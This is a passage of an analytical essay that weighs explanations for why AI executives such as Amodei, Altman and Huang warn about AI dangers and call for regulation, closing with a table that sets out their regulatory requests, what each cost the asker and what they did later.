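Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argues that a frightening warning about AI also implies that the product is good. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, thinks the risks can be real and that the warnings help to sell the technology anyway, "intentional or not", and he doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

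If the warnings are mainly advertising, we would expect them to cluster around fundraising, emphasize how powerful the product is, and stay vague about rules. We would also expect leaders to tone them down once they start to hurt sales.

The timing fits this explanation. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, a few weeks after Amodei's long January essay, and was preparing to go public when he called for a slowdown in September. But Amodei warns so often that almost anything Anthropic does will come shortly after a warning.

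A bigger problem for the theory is that the warnings can put off customers. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reports that they reinforce the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely, which helps with fundraising but makes "a scary pitch to consumers". In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, only 26% viewed AI positively. Several chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, thought the warnings were part fundraising and part self-justification, with some ego. Axios also said the leaders might simply be honest.

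Serazio's own research supports the same conclusion. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Some offered help with a book club or a child's fan letter. Companies evidently prefer to sell convenience when they pay to reach the public. His explanation is therefore much more plausible for investors and large business customers, who may want the most powerful system available, than for ordinary users.

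Warnings can also persuade the wrong audience. In June 2026, days after Amodei asked for a power to block dangerous models, the government took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. A week into the shutdown, Mowshowitz's *AI #173* put the chance that it would end by 1 July at a little under 50%. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), explained that laboratories recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay reduces what they can earn.

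A leader who had talked about danger only to impress buyers had good reason to stop after that, but Amodei asked for more control, and by November he wanted government to be able to stop training inside his company. But Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a delay to its next model, so Serazio could fairly point out that investors don't seem to mind a careful company with a frightening product.

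### Protection from blame and harsher rules

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that monitors automated decision-making, thinks talk of future catastrophe protects companies from rules about present harm. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where cigarette executives decided to answer damaging scientific findings by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by emphasising a huge future danger, which makes current problems look small and suggests that only the makers can control the technology.

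Kayser-Bril's main example is the EU's AI Act. In 2021, the European Commission's documents on AI risk did not mention societal collapse. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He also points out that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 letter kept to the pause they had asked for.

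The order of events doesn't show that the warnings caused the weaker rules. OpenAI had begun lobbying the Commission in June 2022, with ordinary arguments about which uses of AI were risky. The final Act also added duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", so concern about powerful models gave their makers extra work. Kayser-Bril himself doubts there was a secret plan, and thinks the executives more likely noticed that the story was effective and kept telling it.

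A narrower version of the explanation doesn't depend on distraction. Companies worry about lawsuits and dozens of different state laws, so we would expect them to prefer rules for models that don't exist yet, disclosure over liability, and one federal law that overrides the states. We would also expect them to want a record of having asked for regulation, which would be useful after an accident.

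OpenAI fits this description closely. Altman was vague about copyright and lawsuits in 2023, and the company asked for protection from state laws in 2025.

Anthropic fits this explanation only in part. In 2024 it wanted California to rely more on liability, which contradicts the explanation, though it also wanted to limit enforcement before any harm occurred. The October draft fits well because it would override state laws and let officials act only against an imminent danger. Amodei's November essay doesn't fit, because he wrote that a company that obeys an AI law should still be open to lawsuits.

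The blame explanation is the hardest to test. A leader who asks for a law that politicians will refuse gives up nothing, and can point to the refusal after a disaster. That was roughly the situation in September, when PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". The situation may change under a Democratic Congress. If it does, a company that wanted only a record of having asked will probably start finding faults in every bill that has a chance of passing.

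### Leaders who reject the calls

Some people with large financial stakes in AI reject these warnings, most prominently Jensen Huang of Nvidia. In Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He was blunter in January 2026, saying that "very well-respected people who have painted a doomer narrative" had done a lot of damage. Gizmodo reported that he also questioned why people in the industry ask governments for regulation. In March he was milder, saying that "warning is good, scaring is less good", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026).

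By May, Jensen Huang was accusing some chief executives of having a "God complex". He worried that their predictions could lead to shortages of critical workers (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). In July he told Axios (2026) that the idea that AI would end humanity was "complete nonsense", and he wanted Washington to stop letting "science fiction" influence policy.

Investors have focused on motives. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast Sacks co-hosts that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called this "hubristic", according to Fortune (2026). Baker's account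 is second-hand, and Amodei responded to it on X.

Nvidia benefits at least as much as Anthropic when people believe AI is enormously powerful, so if advertising were enough to explain the warnings, Huang should be issuing them too. But he sells chips to nearly every developer, so a slowdown could cut his orders, and rules that drove out small developers would leave him with fewer customers. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’* asks whether he is right or "just talking his book", which means saying what suits his investments. His interests explain his optimism about as well as Amodei's explain his warnings, so we can't tell who is right from their interests alone.

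Meta is a closer comparison, because it trains large models and could easily afford a licence. Its leaders did not sign the extinction statement, and the company opposed SB 1047 and funded state election campaigns, even though rules that burden smaller rivals should have appealed to it. Its leaders' beliefs may explain the difference, and so may its business, since Meta earns its money from advertising and was giving its models away.

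At OpenAI, Altman endorsed pacing in September 2026, while the company's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund the campaign for light national rules. The two share nearly all the same commercial interests. They may disagree, or they may find it convenient to back different sides.

Warnings have also become politically damaging in Washington. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that lawmakers and the White House had come to see the current AI leaders as a political liability. But Huang has influence with the Trump administration, so a chief executive who cared only about official favour in 2026 would have copied him.

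### Motives and policy

Several of the five explanations can be true of the same leader. He can be afraid of AI, trapped in a race with competitors, pleased that his warnings impress investors, and nervous about lawsuits, all at the same time. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that the existential risk narrative has value for companies, but also that good and bad ideas can be "knotted together". Evidence that a warning is profitable doesn't show that it is false.

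A selfish request can produce good policy. In 1906 the largest American meatpackers came to support federal inspection, partly because it would help them sell meat abroad, and the public still got inspected meat. Even if Anthropic privately hoped that evaluators would slow its rivals, the evaluators could find a dangerous fault.

A sincere request can also be badly designed. Anthropic's October draft is an example, if Amodei's account of it is true, because good intentions would not have helped a judge apply it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) sensibly concludes that Trump is foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but that the design should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI.

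Motives matter more for predicting what a company will do next. A company trapped in a race should accept a tougher version of its own proposal if it binds everyone. One seeking protection should withdraw its support when legislators restore liability or remove pre-emption. The table applies the five explanations to the main cases. "Cost" means what the asker stood to lose at the time.

| Case | Control asked for | Cost to the asker | Later conduct | Explanations it fits |
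|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | A licence for models above a capability threshold | Little at first, since existing products seemed exempt | Called prior approval "disastrous" in 2025 | Protection, capture, or a sincere change of mind |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | Almost none | Signatories' companies split over SB 1047 | Sincere concern and advertising equally |
| OpenAI on SB 1047, August 2024 | Federal rules instead of state ones | Little, since no comparable federal law was close | Asked for protection from state laws in 2025 | Protection |
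| Musk on SB 1047, August 2024 | Passage of the bill | Possible liability for his own company | Endorsed pacing in 2026 but promised nothing | Sincere concern, with rivalry |
| Anthropic on SB 1047, July 2024 | Liability and less enforcement before harm | Moderate, since it accepted liability | Endorsed SB 53, then asked for stricter rules in 2026 | Sincere concern, some protection |
| Amodei, June 2026 | A government power to block releases | Potentially high, as the Fable 5 shutdown showed | Staff drafted a weaker bill, and he then asked for more in November | Sincere concern |
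| Amodei, September 2026 | Evaluators, then an industrywide slowdown | Low for evaluators, high for a real slowdown | Brought in evaluators | Collective action, sincere concern |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Court orders against imminent dangers, with pre-emption | Low | Promised changes after criticism | Protection, and capture in Carney's sense |
| Amodei, November 2026 | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | High if it became law, modest for the 14 days adopted | Too recent to judge | Collective action, sincere concern, and advertising to investors |
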